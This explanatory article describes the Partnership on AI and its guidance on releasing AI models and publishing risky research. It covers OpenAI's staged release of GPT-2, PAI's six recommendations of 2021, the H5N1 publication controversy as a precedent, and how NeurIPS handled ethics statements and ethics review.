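# The Partnership on AI's guidance on publishing AI research and releasing models

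## What the Partnership on AI is and why it took up the question of release

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a non-profit organisation in San Francisco that brings technology companies together with universities, civil society groups and media organisations to work out good practice in artificial intelligence. In May 2021 it published a white paper with six recommendations on publishing AI research that others could misuse. In October 2023 it published guidance on deploying foundation models, which are models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Both documents are voluntary, and PAI has no power to enforce them. PAI took up the question of release because the research laboratory OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019 and declined to publish the full version.

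### Founders, partners and money

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society (PAI) on 28 September 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that each company would hold a seat on a ten-member board and that the organisation would carry out research and recommend best practices. Apple joined the board in January 2017. According to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017), six other directors joined at the same time, including Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI, which was still a non-profit. PAI's own accounts disagree about the number of founding companies, probably because Apple joined so early. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives six, while *Progress Through Partnership*, its tenth-anniversary timeline, gives five.

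The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations. A roster in Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, from before the most recent changes, lists eighteen directors, nine from each group if OpenAI now counts as a company and the BBC as a non-profit. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, directors approve the overall research and strategic framework but do not decide what individual projects conclude. The Partnership on AI announced that Jatin Aythora of BBC Research & Development succeeded Jerremy Holland of Apple as chair in 2026.

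The Partnership on AI (2025) counted 128 partners in 16 countries for 2024, and its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists about 140. The list includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the Associated Press, the Wikimedia Foundation, the Alan Turing Institute and UNICEF. It does not include Anthropic or the large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Even if every partner followed PAI's advice on release, some of the most capable models would still come from developers outside the partnership.

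Joining obliges a partner to do very little. An organisation applies, the board approves the application, and the organisation, if it is a company, then makes an annual charitable contribution. In return, partners may join working groups and help shape what PAI publishes. Partnership on AI's *About Us* describes these as opportunities, and neither it nor the governance rules require partners to adopt the resulting recommendations.

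PAI's income is small compared with that of its corporate members. In 2024 it took in just over $9.0 million, including about $8.4 million in contributions and grants, and spent about $8.4 million, according to Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). In 2023 it ran a deficit of about $1.5 million. In the 2025 accounts, companies supplied 53% of revenue and philanthropic foundations 47%.

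Critics call PAI an industry-convened body, which accurately describes its founding. Technology companies announced it, and six of them funded its early years with multi-year grants. The label reflects a suspicion that companies sponsor work on ethics so that governments will leave them alone. The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) made that charge against large technology companies in general, focusing mainly on their influence over universities. PAI rejects the description. "We are not an industry or trade group nor an advocacy organization", it told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, in a submission on models with public weights. PAI can point to the even split of its board and to its rule that the main corporate money is general support, which donors cannot earmark. The rule makes it harder for a company to buy a particular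 result, but PAI still depends on companies for half its directors and more than half its revenue, and its guidance on release is largely advice to those same companies about their own products.

### What it means to release a model

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. They can also train it further on data they choose to change how it behaves, which may include removing the developer's safeguards.

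In an open release, which PAI calls "open access", the developer publishes at least the weights and may add the training data and code. In a restricted release, the weights stay on machines that the developer controls, and outsiders send requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer can then see how people use the model, limit the number of requests, close abusive accounts, and repair or withdraw the model. A staged release widens access in steps, with time between them to study the effects. The steps can go from a small model to a large one, or from a few trusted users to everybody.

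Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have made. A safeguard added later protects only those who choose to download the new version. The Partnership on AI made the same point in its submission to the US agency, and added that monitoring and moderating an open model after release is difficult. Too much caution is therefore easier to correct than too much openness, since a developer that has withheld a model can still release it later.

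Staging can use this inequality only while the developer controls the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability AI offered it as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 generates coherent paragraphs of text, which was new enough in 2019 to cause alarm. OpenAI trained it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. When it announced the model on 14 February, it published only the smallest. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own account of the release, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write that OpenAI feared people might use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social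 media. Larger models tended to write coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI released the models one at a time, from smallest to largest, over nine months.

| Month in 2019 | Size released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A blog post and a paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, and a baseline method for detecting the model's text |
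| August | 774 million | The first version of OpenAI's report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

(The two middle models appear as 345 and 762 million in Lawfare and some other accounts, which use an older count.)

OpenAI used the intervals partly to let outsiders study the models it was withholding. It made agreements with research groups at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Their research topics included how readily readers believe machine-written disinformation and how extremists might use the model. The standard agreement required partners to report to OpenAI every four weeks, share any manuscript with it 30 days before submitting to a publisher, and get its written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.

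Its staff also watched public forums for signs of misuse. They found some people discussing misuse, most of them with little technical understanding, but no direct misuse of GPT-2. By November, Solaiman and colleagues were citing this as one reason to release the largest model. This is fairly weak evidence because, as they acknowledged, they could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminal groups. One would also expect to see no misuse over those nine months whether the staged release had worked or the model had never been very dangerous.

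The delay helped only until somebody else built an equivalent, and students were soon trying to. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish a replica of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how far such efforts had got, and before its first announcement it had not known whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar systems. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the effect of one laboratory's decision often depends on what the others decide, and that laboratories needed ways of talking to each other before they published.

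Reactions to the original announcement had divided roughly by profession. Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was deliberately creating hype, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and many felt it was damaging the academic norm of openness by making the work harder to replicate and verify. Some commentators accused the lab of fear-mongering, Lawfare reported, and others suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI". People who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased. They valued the attempt to start a norm, even if this model was not especially risky.

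The two camps were partly addressing different questions. The researchers asked whether GPT-2 justified the precaution, which was hard for them to check without the larger models, while the policy specialists asked whether the field would have a procedure ready when a more dangerous model arrived. Someone could think OpenAI overstated the danger in 2019 and still want such a procedure, but a laboratory acting alone would have struggled to supply it because its competitors had good reason to suspect its motives.

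### From a dinner to a project

In early March 2019, within weeks of the announcement, PAI and OpenAI hosted a dinner for members of the AI community. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes the dinner's question as whether a review of research before open publication could be workable and productive. The subject was delicate for PAI because its founding tenets include a commitment to open research. OpenAI already had a tie to PAI through Amodei, who had joined PAI's board two years earlier.

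The dinner led to a project on publication norms, to which OpenAI contributed during 2019. In November, Solaiman and colleagues reported that several partners were already trying out processes based on this early work. Their examples were Salesforce, a software company that had published a language model called CTRL, and a contest in detecting faked video, on which a PAI steering committee advised Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon.

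On its project page, the Partnership on AI (PAI) explained why it thought the problem needed an organisation like itself. If one laboratory delays a release to work on safeguards, a competitor may use the delay to launch a similar system without any. A conference that requires all data to be public may reject a paper because its team thought it irresponsible to publish the training data. PAI also warned that a company might keep its work secret for commercial reasons and call this responsibility. Critics of the GPT-2 decision had voiced a similar suspicion.

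Other sciences offered precedents, though none fitted AI well. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first, who can then fix it before the flaw becomes public. The Partnership on AI saw that this practice is hard to apply to AI. If a researcher discovers a way to make realistic fake video, there is no manufacturer to notify, because the technique exploits a weakness in human eyesight.

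PAI put draft resources on the same page and asked for comments. One listed alternatives to full publication. A researcher could delay a release until safeguards were ready, release in stages, tie the release to an outside event such as a rival's publication, or announce a date in advance. They could also give trusted groups access first, or give the public an interface without the underlying model. PAI presented these options as ways to make misuse harder and less convenient and to gain time for preparation, not as permanent barriers. A second draft listed questions for researchers to ask themselves before publishing, such as why they might, a year later, regret having published or having decided not to.

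PAI opened the discussion to a wider public in 2020 by holding two meetups with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group, on 13 and 20 May. The institute wrote up its conclusions that September in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020). Its six proposals included expert panels to help with publication decisions, statements of broader impact at every conference, and stricter peer review for papers that reviewers judge to be riskier. Researchers would also have to publish the results they expected before starting work. Another proposal, longer page limits so that researchers could report negative results, was more about improving science in general than about dangerous models.

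The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also saw risks in its own ideas. It warned that an impact statement written after the research was finished could become an "ethics stamp" on a bad project, and it considered the worry that strict norms would constrain innovation or create a "black market" for AI research. PAI also held smaller consultations, studied how biosecurity and cybersecurity handle hazardous findings, and ran a workshop at the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

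These meetings did not produce agreement. According to the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), some researchers told PAI that the consequences of their work were outside their remit and that they should attend only to scientific progress. Others felt responsible but had no idea what to do. Those who accepted the general aim disagreed strongly about how much openness to give up for how much safety. PAI decided that research was moving too fast to wait for a consensus, and published its recommendations on 6 May 2021.

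## The 2021 recommendations on publishing risky research

PAI wrote its white paper for individual researchers, leaders of research groups, and the conferences and journals that publish the results. The paper addresses downstream consequences, PAI's term for the effects research has on society once other people apply it. PAI distinguished these from research ethics, which covers how a study treats its participants and handles their data. A study can follow every rule of research ethics and still produce a tool that harms people who never took part in it. PAI used "publication" broadly to include blog posts, open-source code and preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

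Rosie Campbell of PAI led the project and the writing. Staff of Google, the software company ServiceNow and the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* contributed significantly, and people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft gave comments. According to a disclaimer in the acknowledgments, readers should not take the document as the view of any specific member, and contributors did not necessarily speak for their employers. A company could therefore belong to PAI and have its staff help with the drafting without agreeing to any of the six recommendations.

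| Recommendation | Who acts | When | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclose more in papers | Authors | While writing up | A statement of the paper's contribution and motive, its likely consequences and the computing power used |
| 2. Make discussion of consequences normal | Authors and their colleagues | Throughout a project | Seminars and conversations, and sometimes a changed method |
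| 3. Review consequences earlier | Principal investigators, managers and other leaders | From the first research idea | An amended plan or, in the more formal versions, an approval |
| 4. Commend people who identify harms | The same leaders | Whenever somebody raises a risk | Credit for the person who raised it |
| 5. Add consequences to peer review | Conferences and journals | During ordinary review | A judgement of how seriously the authors considered consequences |
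| 6. Review risky papers separately | Conferences and journals, with outside experts | Before publication | Publication in full, in altered form or not at all |

The recommendations are easier to judge with an example. Suppose a university group has found a way to convincingly put one person's face onto another's in video, using only a single photograph, and wants to present the method at a large conference.

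### What PAI asks of researchers

The first recommendation is that authors voluntarily report three things, even if a conference does not ask for them and even if the paper will never be peer reviewed.

PAI recommends that researchers first make clear how much their paper contributes and what the work is for. In PAI's example, researchers publishing a face-swapping paper could name digital effects in films as a legitimate use and point readers to algorithms that detect manipulated images. They would then have to weigh the likely abuses against this use. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, noted that people were already using face-swapping tools to harass journalists.

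Authors should also discuss downstream consequences, and as a rule of thumb, PAI says the amount of original reflection should match the size of the paper's contribution. Papers on face-swapping all share the same broad risks, and the statements would soon become generic if each one listed them all. PAI therefore wants authors to concentrate on the capability their own paper adds and to cite earlier work for the rest. A group that had made an existing method slightly sharper could write a sentence or two with a citation. The imagined group's method needs only one photograph of the target. If earlier methods needed many, the new one exposes almost anybody with a picture online, and the group ought to discuss that change at length.

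The proportionality rule is based on novelty, but work that isn't very novel can still be dangerous. In a footnote, the Partnership on AI concedes that a small improvement to a technology with well-known harms could push it past a tipping point into widespread use. It leaves such cases to the separate review in the sixth recommendation, because making authors list familiar harms again achieves little. That is reasonable, but it assumes somebody will notice the tipping point. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "slow drip problem", in which research advances so continuously that it is hard to separate dangerous work from harmless work. Under the rule, each paper in such a sequence could properly cite the one before it without any author having to consider where the research was leading.

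The last item is the amount of computing power the project used. This helps others to reproduce the work and estimate its environmental cost, but PAI is mainly interested in what it reveals about who could misuse the research. A student with a grudge could build another face-swapping model if it trains in a day on one graphics processor, but only a well-funded organisation could if training takes hundreds of processors several weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication gives the most help to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it themselves. A figure for computing power helps to estimate how many people are in that zone. It is less useful if the researchers also publish the trained weights, because running a model takes far less computing power than training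 one.

The second recommendation is that researchers make a habit of discussing consequences throughout a project. PAI suggests that they hold seminars on their own work, collaborate with people in other disciplines, and ask what applications their managers or advisers foresee. It also recommends design fiction, in which people imagine a product or a scene from a world where the technology is common. These practices may change what the group builds, though they don't lead to a decision. For example, a colleague might persuade the imagined group to add a watermark to every video the system produces, or to require consent from the person whose face it copies. Ovadya and Whittlestone list both among the safeguards for systems of this kind, but caution that none is perfect.

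### What PAI asks of research leaders

The Partnership on AI (PAI) recommends that research leaders start reviewing a project's consequences while it is still an idea. The review can take any form, from regular conversations to a standard approval process, but it should be more thorough where the applications are high-stakes or the work is likely to advance the state of the art significantly. PAI's suggestions include hiring a social scientist, seeking the views of groups the technology might harm, and splitting a seminar into one group that thinks up misuses and another that thinks up remedies. Ideally, leaders should also tell others how their process works. Some companies already reviewed research internally in 2021, but PAI observed that they rarely published the details, so outsiders often could not tell whether reviewers considered the consequences for society.

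The argument for starting early is that a plan is easier to change than a finished paper. PAI had already heard this at the dinner it held with OpenAI in March 2019, where guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, which for some groups was in video synthesis. According to Leibowicz and colleagues, many guests said that a technology's effects are easier to shape during design than once the research is complete, and that it may be better not to start a project than to finish it and then withhold it. PAI built its whole scheme around this idea, arguing that if teams deal with risks in advance, conferences and journals should rarely need to withhold a paper.

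This review is the first point where someone other than the authors could stop the face-swapping project. The head of the laboratory might ask the group to develop a detector alongside the method, or to drop the project. In a company with a formal approval process, a manager could refuse to let the group submit the paper.

PAI considered giving the job to institutional review boards, the committees that protect human participants in federally funded research in the United States, but saw four obstacles. Much AI research is privately funded, so the boards don't cover it. They generally consider risks to participants, not to wider society. Countries run their equivalents very differently, and the process is slow and expensive to set up. PAI admitted that its informal alternative is less rigorous than these boards, but defended it as practice for something stricter.

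The fourth recommendation is that leaders support and commend people who point out harms. Researchers have good reasons to keep quiet, since a funder may withdraw, a conference may reject the paper on ethical grounds, or a rival may publish first while a review delays theirs. PAI does not detail what commendation would involve, but the other recommendations rely on it. If a doctoral student in the imagined group realises that the new videos defeat existing detectors, that student may be the only person who knows, and the people who later decide about publication need to hear of it.

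### Peer review and the separate panel

PAI addresses conferences and journals last. Its fifth recommendation is that they add downstream consequences to the criteria of ordinary peer review, as NeurIPS had begun to do in 2020. Reviewers would judge how well authors had discussed the consequences, much as they judge whether authors know the earlier literature, and would count a thin discussion against the paper. They would not decide whether the research was too dangerous to publish.

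PAI thought publishers had their own interest in this. In June 2020, a large group of researchers wrote an open letter to Springer about a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. A university had announced that Springer would publish it. Springer replied that the paper had only been under consideration for a conference and had been rejected, but by then the affair was public.

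Reviewers applying the fifth recommendation could give the face-swapping paper full marks for a frank and detailed account of how people will abuse the method, but that account would not make the paper any safer. PAI's sixth recommendation is for papers like this, and it is the only one that provides for withholding research at the point of publication.

The Partnership on AI recommends that conferences and journals set up a review process, separate from peer review, with a diverse panel of experts from several disciplines. It wants a separate process because assessing a paper's risks requires different knowledge. A specialist in computer vision can tell whether a face-swapping method works, but may not know whether fraudsters would want it or how quickly video platforms could respond. The panel would consider papers flagged as posing a significant risk that are otherwise good enough to accept.

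The panel's first task is to find a way to publish the work in some form. PAI mentions three milder measures that would each apply to the face-swapping paper. The panel could ask the authors to redact part of it, perhaps the training details that make the results realistic. It could propose a staged release, starting with a version that produces only small or blurred video while others improve their detectors. Or the authors could publish the full paper and give the code only to people they have vetted.

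PAI took these options from Ovadya and Whittlestone, who argued that a choice between "release" and "don't release" was polarising the debate. Their account of hazards helps to explain why a partial release might work. People with no technical skill can use a finished program, but using code, data or trained models takes some. A published idea may only alert people to a possibility. Publishing the idea but withholding the program and the code therefore excludes the least skilled misusers, who may also be the most numerous.

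Ovadya and Whittlestone gave an example close to the imagined paper. Face2Face is a technique for changing a person's expressions in video in real time. Its developers did not share their code, and three years later nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product, which Ovadya and Whittlestone thought made harmful use "vastly less likely". It is hard to know how much the missing code contributed, since they also mention a shortage of engineers. By 2019, the public could manipulate faces anyway with a more accessible program called DeepFake.

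Vetting is also difficult. Ovadya and Whittlestone report that researchers were using improvised, error-prone web searches to check people who requested their models. On its project page, PAI added that anyone can claim to be working on detecting fake video, and that turning people away may bring accusations of gatekeeping.

PAI says that publication in some form "cannot always be guaranteed", so the panel may conclude that no version of the paper is safe enough. PAI does not specify who then makes the final decision, but it encourages each conference or journal to define the roles of editors, programme chairs, referees and ethics experts. For the face-swapping paper, the programme chairs would probably decide after considering the panel's advice.

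In its discussion of scientific openness, PAI reserved redaction and staged release for "rare cases where the risks outweigh the benefits of open publication", so it meant even these milder measures to be exceptional. It held that the responsible course for most research is to publish as widely as possible, so that society gets the benefits and other people can find and study the harms.

PAI also cautioned strongly against judging a paper solely by the severity of the risks that its author admits. If two groups submitted nearly the same face-swapping method, and one described ten serious abuses while the other mentioned two mild ones, a panel that relied on these statements would hold back the first paper and pass the second. Authors would then learn to understate the risks. They may also overlook the worst danger in their own work, so the panel needs other information. PAI's caution does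 not entirely remove the problem, because PAI never says who flags papers for the panel. If ordinary reviewers do so after reading the authors' statements, a candid author's paper is still more likely to be flagged.

By the end of this process, three parties have had a chance to withhold the face-swapping method: the authors at any time, the head of their laboratory during the project, and the conference just before publication. Only the conference is independent of the group, and it can only refuse to publish the paper. The authors can still post the paper and code online, and may have done so months earlier. PAI acknowledged that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review, so it addressed the first two recommendations to researchers directly, but it proposed no penalty for authors who publish anyway.

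The Partnership's project page had suggestions for authors who were willing to wait but afraid of losing credit. They could publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string of characters computed from the text, to prove later that the text had existed when the hash was published. They could also keep a log of accepted but delayed papers to show to employers.

A more basic objection is that another group will publish the same thing anyway. The guests at the 2019 dinner expected that a decision not to publish might delay similar research by only a few months or years. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the "defector problem", in which those who ignore an agreement to hold back gain an advantage over those who keep it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this argument out of their decisions and ask instead what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".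 This is a good answer when every group uses the others as an excuse, but it is less convincing for a single conference that cannot influence the others, because the conference would lose the paper and perhaps delay the technology very little. Researchers also disagreed about how open to be. When PAI and OpenAI polled 20 of them after the dinner, there were significant groups in favour of openness in almost all cases, of review before publication, and of sharing within trusted circles. They did agree that if the field was going to restrict openness, it should do so by common rules.

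### What PAI left for later

Common rules would need some agreement about which research is risky, and PAI had none to offer. It suggested that the field might sort research into risk levels, like the biosafety levels used in biological laboratories. These run from level 1, where people work at an open bench, to level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola and requires airlocks and special clothing. PAI listed features that might put AI research on a higher level. They include making an activity vastly easier to carry out at scale, departing radically from common designs, affecting vulnerable communities, and enabling the impersonation of humans. The face-swapping method has the last of these features and probably the first.

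The list is incomplete, as PAI said, and it has no thresholds, so two conferences could use it and flag quite different papers. PAI pointed out that journals had an easier time with stem-cell research, where they could follow guidance from an international society of specialists. The comparison with biosafety is also loose, because biosafety levels specify how laboratory staff should contain a microbe they are working with, whereas levels for AI research would have to deal with information after it has left the laboratory.

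PAI left several practical matters open as well. It wanted a database of experts who could advise researchers and reviewers, but noted that some of them would have no employer to cover their time. It proposed that authors disclose any corporate edits to their papers, but did not know how anyone would enforce this. It also said that AI, unlike aviation, had no common protocols for deploying products, such as safety standards and methods of risk analysis. This was a large gap, because in AI there is often no clear line between publishing research and launching a product. A company could put the face-swapping method into a phone app without any review by a programme chair or a panel. PAI's 2023 guidance covered deployment, but only for foundation models.

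The remaining recommendation was an advisory body for the whole field, modelled on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biological research that could be misused. The United States created the NSABB after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, and PAI hoped the AI field would not need a similar shock before creating its own.

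### The H5N1 papers

The best-known test of the board came in the autumn of 2011. Two laboratories had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus that is highly dangerous to humans, to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had sent his to *Nature*.

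The board thought the world should know such a virus was possible, but feared the details would enable others to make one. It recommended that the journals publish the papers with those details removed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, agreed. The advice was not binding, but the journals held the papers back, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota.

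In February 2012 the scientists presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting, then revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March and changed its mind. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The majority concluded that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. It also thought the information could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and that redaction by the United States might damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparedness depends on. The six dissenters concluded that the revised Fouchier paper would enable misuse in the near term.

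Even then, Fouchier could not submit his revised manuscript. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported on 20 April that the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop him. Both papers had already been delayed for months, but by advice rather than law.

PAI was cautious about this precedent because an American board could not cover a global field and, since the board had reversed itself, nobody could know whether the journals would have followed its first recommendation to the end. PAI slightly undersold the precedent, since two leading journals did delay publication in response to non-binding advice. But the board had advantages that an AI panel would lack. A government agency had paid for the research and supported the advice, and the virus was subject to federal security rules with periodic inspections.

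The episode also shows how difficult PAI's milder measures can be. Redaction makes sense only if the people who need the missing details can still get them, and all NSABB members, including the dissenters, agreed that a mechanism for sharing sensitive findings with such people was critically needed. An AI conference that wanted to give code to vetted researchers would face the same difficulty with fewer resources. It is also hard to judge whether a text would enable misuse, and 18 experts with the same manuscripts and a classified security briefing could not agree. The board concluded that such problems should be identified early in the research rather than when a manuscript is ready, which supports PAI's emphasis on its third recommendation.

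The United States has since put its binding rules at that earlier stage. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in specified ways, and sends borderline proposals to an independent review body. A scientist who fails to report such research can lose eligibility for federal life-science funds for up to five years. The policy's language on publication is much softer. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors could review a risky manuscript more stringently than usual. The field that PAI took as its model therefore still relies on advice at the stage where PAI's sixth recommendation would apply.

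The board has been less active lately. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* lists five voting members out of a possible 25 and no meeting after November 2024. According to that page, the board's current assignment includes AI models that could help people design pathogens, and when developers should release them.

### The harms PAI feared from its own advice

PAI devoted six pages of the white paper to how its recommendations could backfire. The most obvious problem was that authors would spend time on statements that they could have spent on research, and peer reviewers, who were already overstretched, would have more to do. PAI replied that a database of experts might help, but it had just listed that database as future work.

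PAI also worried that researchers who have dealt with slow and arbitrary review boards might grow resentful, see the whole subject as box-ticking, and become more sceptical of measures that do work. It listed mistakes to avoid, such as giving authors no examples to follow or taking longer over a review than the pace of the field allows. Even a process that ran smoothly could give people a false sense of security. If the face-swapping authors, their laboratory and the conference had all completed their reviews, everyone might assume that somebody had found the serious risks. PAI's answer was to keep reconsidering the consequences as the research develops, which is sensible but hard to do for a paper that is already out.

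Several of the fears concerned incentives. Authors might hide serious risks to avoid rejection, which is why there is a rule against judging papers solely by what authors admit. Companies might write at length about minor issues to draw attention away from their core business. Authors might also understate their contribution, because the proportionality rule asks for less reflection on smaller contributions. The Partnership on AI gave no remedy for this last problem, but little may be needed, since authors who want a conference to accept their paper have a strong reason to claim as much novelty as they can.

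A discussion of misuse could also serve as a "roadmap" for people who want to cause harm. For example, the face-swapping researchers might explain which kinds of fraud their method suits best, which could help a fraudster. PAI suggested that conferences could still require the discussion for review but remove the sensitive parts before publication. This would keep some harmful ideas from the public, but it would also prevent other researchers from learning how the authors had thought about risk, which was part of the discussion's purpose.

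PAI feared that researchers would feel pressure to pursue only work with obvious benefits, even though many useful things have come from research that had no clear use at first. It also feared that reviewers might mistake harmless work for dangerous work and reject it. Its main protection for scientific freedom was to limit redaction and staged release to rare cases.

The last concern was that people disagree about what counts as harm, because values differ between individuals and cultures. Some ethical ideas are also hard to express in English, the language of most AI papers. PAI proposed more discussion at conferences and suggested that workshops accept stories and parables as well as formal statements. It also pointed to international human rights law as a source of standards that many countries already share. It described the recommendations as a first step, to be tried and revised as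 people learned their drawbacks and whether they worked.

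## What conferences and laboratories did after 2021

NeurIPS was already trying several of these ideas when PAI published them. For its 2020 conference it required every paper to include a statement of broader impact, and it sent a few papers to ethics reviewers. On 26 March 2021, almost six weeks before PAI's white paper appeared, it announced a checklist to replace the statement. The white paper therefore did not prompt these first measures, and PAI did not claim credit for them. PAI may have had a little influence through a workshop on broader impacts that it ran at the 2020 conference. According to Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, the 2021 chairs took account of views expressed there when they reconsidered the statement.

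### What authors wrote in 2020

The short instructions for the statement required authors to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The text did not count towards the page limit, and anyone whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply. The organisers were less clear about the grounds for rejection. In their FAQ, they promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but in the call for papers they said they might reject one for ethical reasons. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, thought this invited confusion. The two rules are compatible, since a paper with an excellent statement can still present dangerous research, but an author worried about rejection might well have disclosed as little as possible.

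Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers that year, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference. According to Nanayakkara and colleagues, respondents were nonchalant about the statement and saw it as a burden, although most had spent less than two hours on it. They were also unsure how anyone would assess it and wanted examples to follow. The sample was small, but the conference's chairs heard much the same from authors and concluded that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility.

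Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements had a mean length of 169 words and a median of 138. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". Opting out was most common in theory (25%) and optimisation (24%) and rare in applied work (2%).

The lengths are less reassuring, since statements in papers on computer vision, the field that includes face-swapping and facial recognition, averaged 166 words, slightly below the mean for all subjects. Statements in papers on natural language processing averaged 340 words, but the average falls to 223 without OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which had the longest statement of all at 4,337 words.

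Authors also tended to emphasize positive effects. On average, a statement contained synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Counting words is a crude method, because an author who denies any negative effects still adds to the negative count, but Nanayakkara and colleagues found a similar tendency when they read a random sample of 300 statements. Some authors left out negative consequences. Others named a broad field in which people might use their work without explaining how it would affect that field, or wrote that the consequences were hard to discuss because they depended on the application. A few did far better, including one group that worked through the case of parole decisions in detail.

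The NeurIPS requirement was close to a trial of PAI's first recommendation, and the results were mediocre. PAI asked authors to do voluntarily, in every paper, what many had covered in only a paragraph when NeurIPS made it compulsory. PAI's advice to focus on what a paper adds might have made the statements less vague. Ashurst and colleagues cautioned against judging the idea's full potential from the first year, when authors had little guidance. Both studies covered only accepted papers, so they cannot show whether a poor statement ever hurt an author's chances of acceptance.

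The checklist that replaced the statement in 2021 asked whether authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts of their work, and let them decide where in the paper to do so. The question no longer covered positive impacts, which made it harder for authors to use their answers to promote their work. But without a separate section, reviewers had to search the paper for the discussion.

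### What the ethics reviewers found

| NeurIPS | Submissions | Papers flagged for ethics review | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13, counting only papers with strong technical reviews | 4 rejected, 7 accepted conditionally |
| 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted conditionally and later in full |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500, in two official counts | 4 dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
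| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | No figures in the organisers' report |

In 2020 the chairs appointed an ethics adviser and a pool of 22 reviewers. The reviewers saw a paper only if someone had flagged it and the technical reviewers liked it. According to the chairs' account, reproduced in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), thirteen papers met both conditions. The chairs rejected four of them for ethical reasons and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as discussing the risks more clearly or removing a problematic dataset. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) dates the power to reject a paper solely on ethical grounds to 2021, which is hard to reconcile with this account. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reported four rejections.

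The organisers changed the purpose of the review the following year. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) described it as "educational, not prohibitive". The organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned them to every flagged paper, including those with no chance of acceptance, so that all authors could learn from the comments. The conference rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds, because its authors could not have made the necessary changes before the final deadline. The separate datasets and benchmarks track rejected another paper partly for ethical reasons.

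The number of papers in ethics review rose about twentyfold, while rejections on ethical grounds in the main track fell from four to one. The rejection rates aren't comparable, because the 2020 reviewers saw only papers that were otherwise likely to be accepted. But the organisers had plainly decided against using ethics review as a barrier to acceptance.

Flagging was also unreliable. In 2021 NeurIPS ran an experiment in which two independent committees each reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but still rarely. Some reviewers flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. Others missed papers on generating faces and voices, which the chairs found late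 in the process by searching for keywords.

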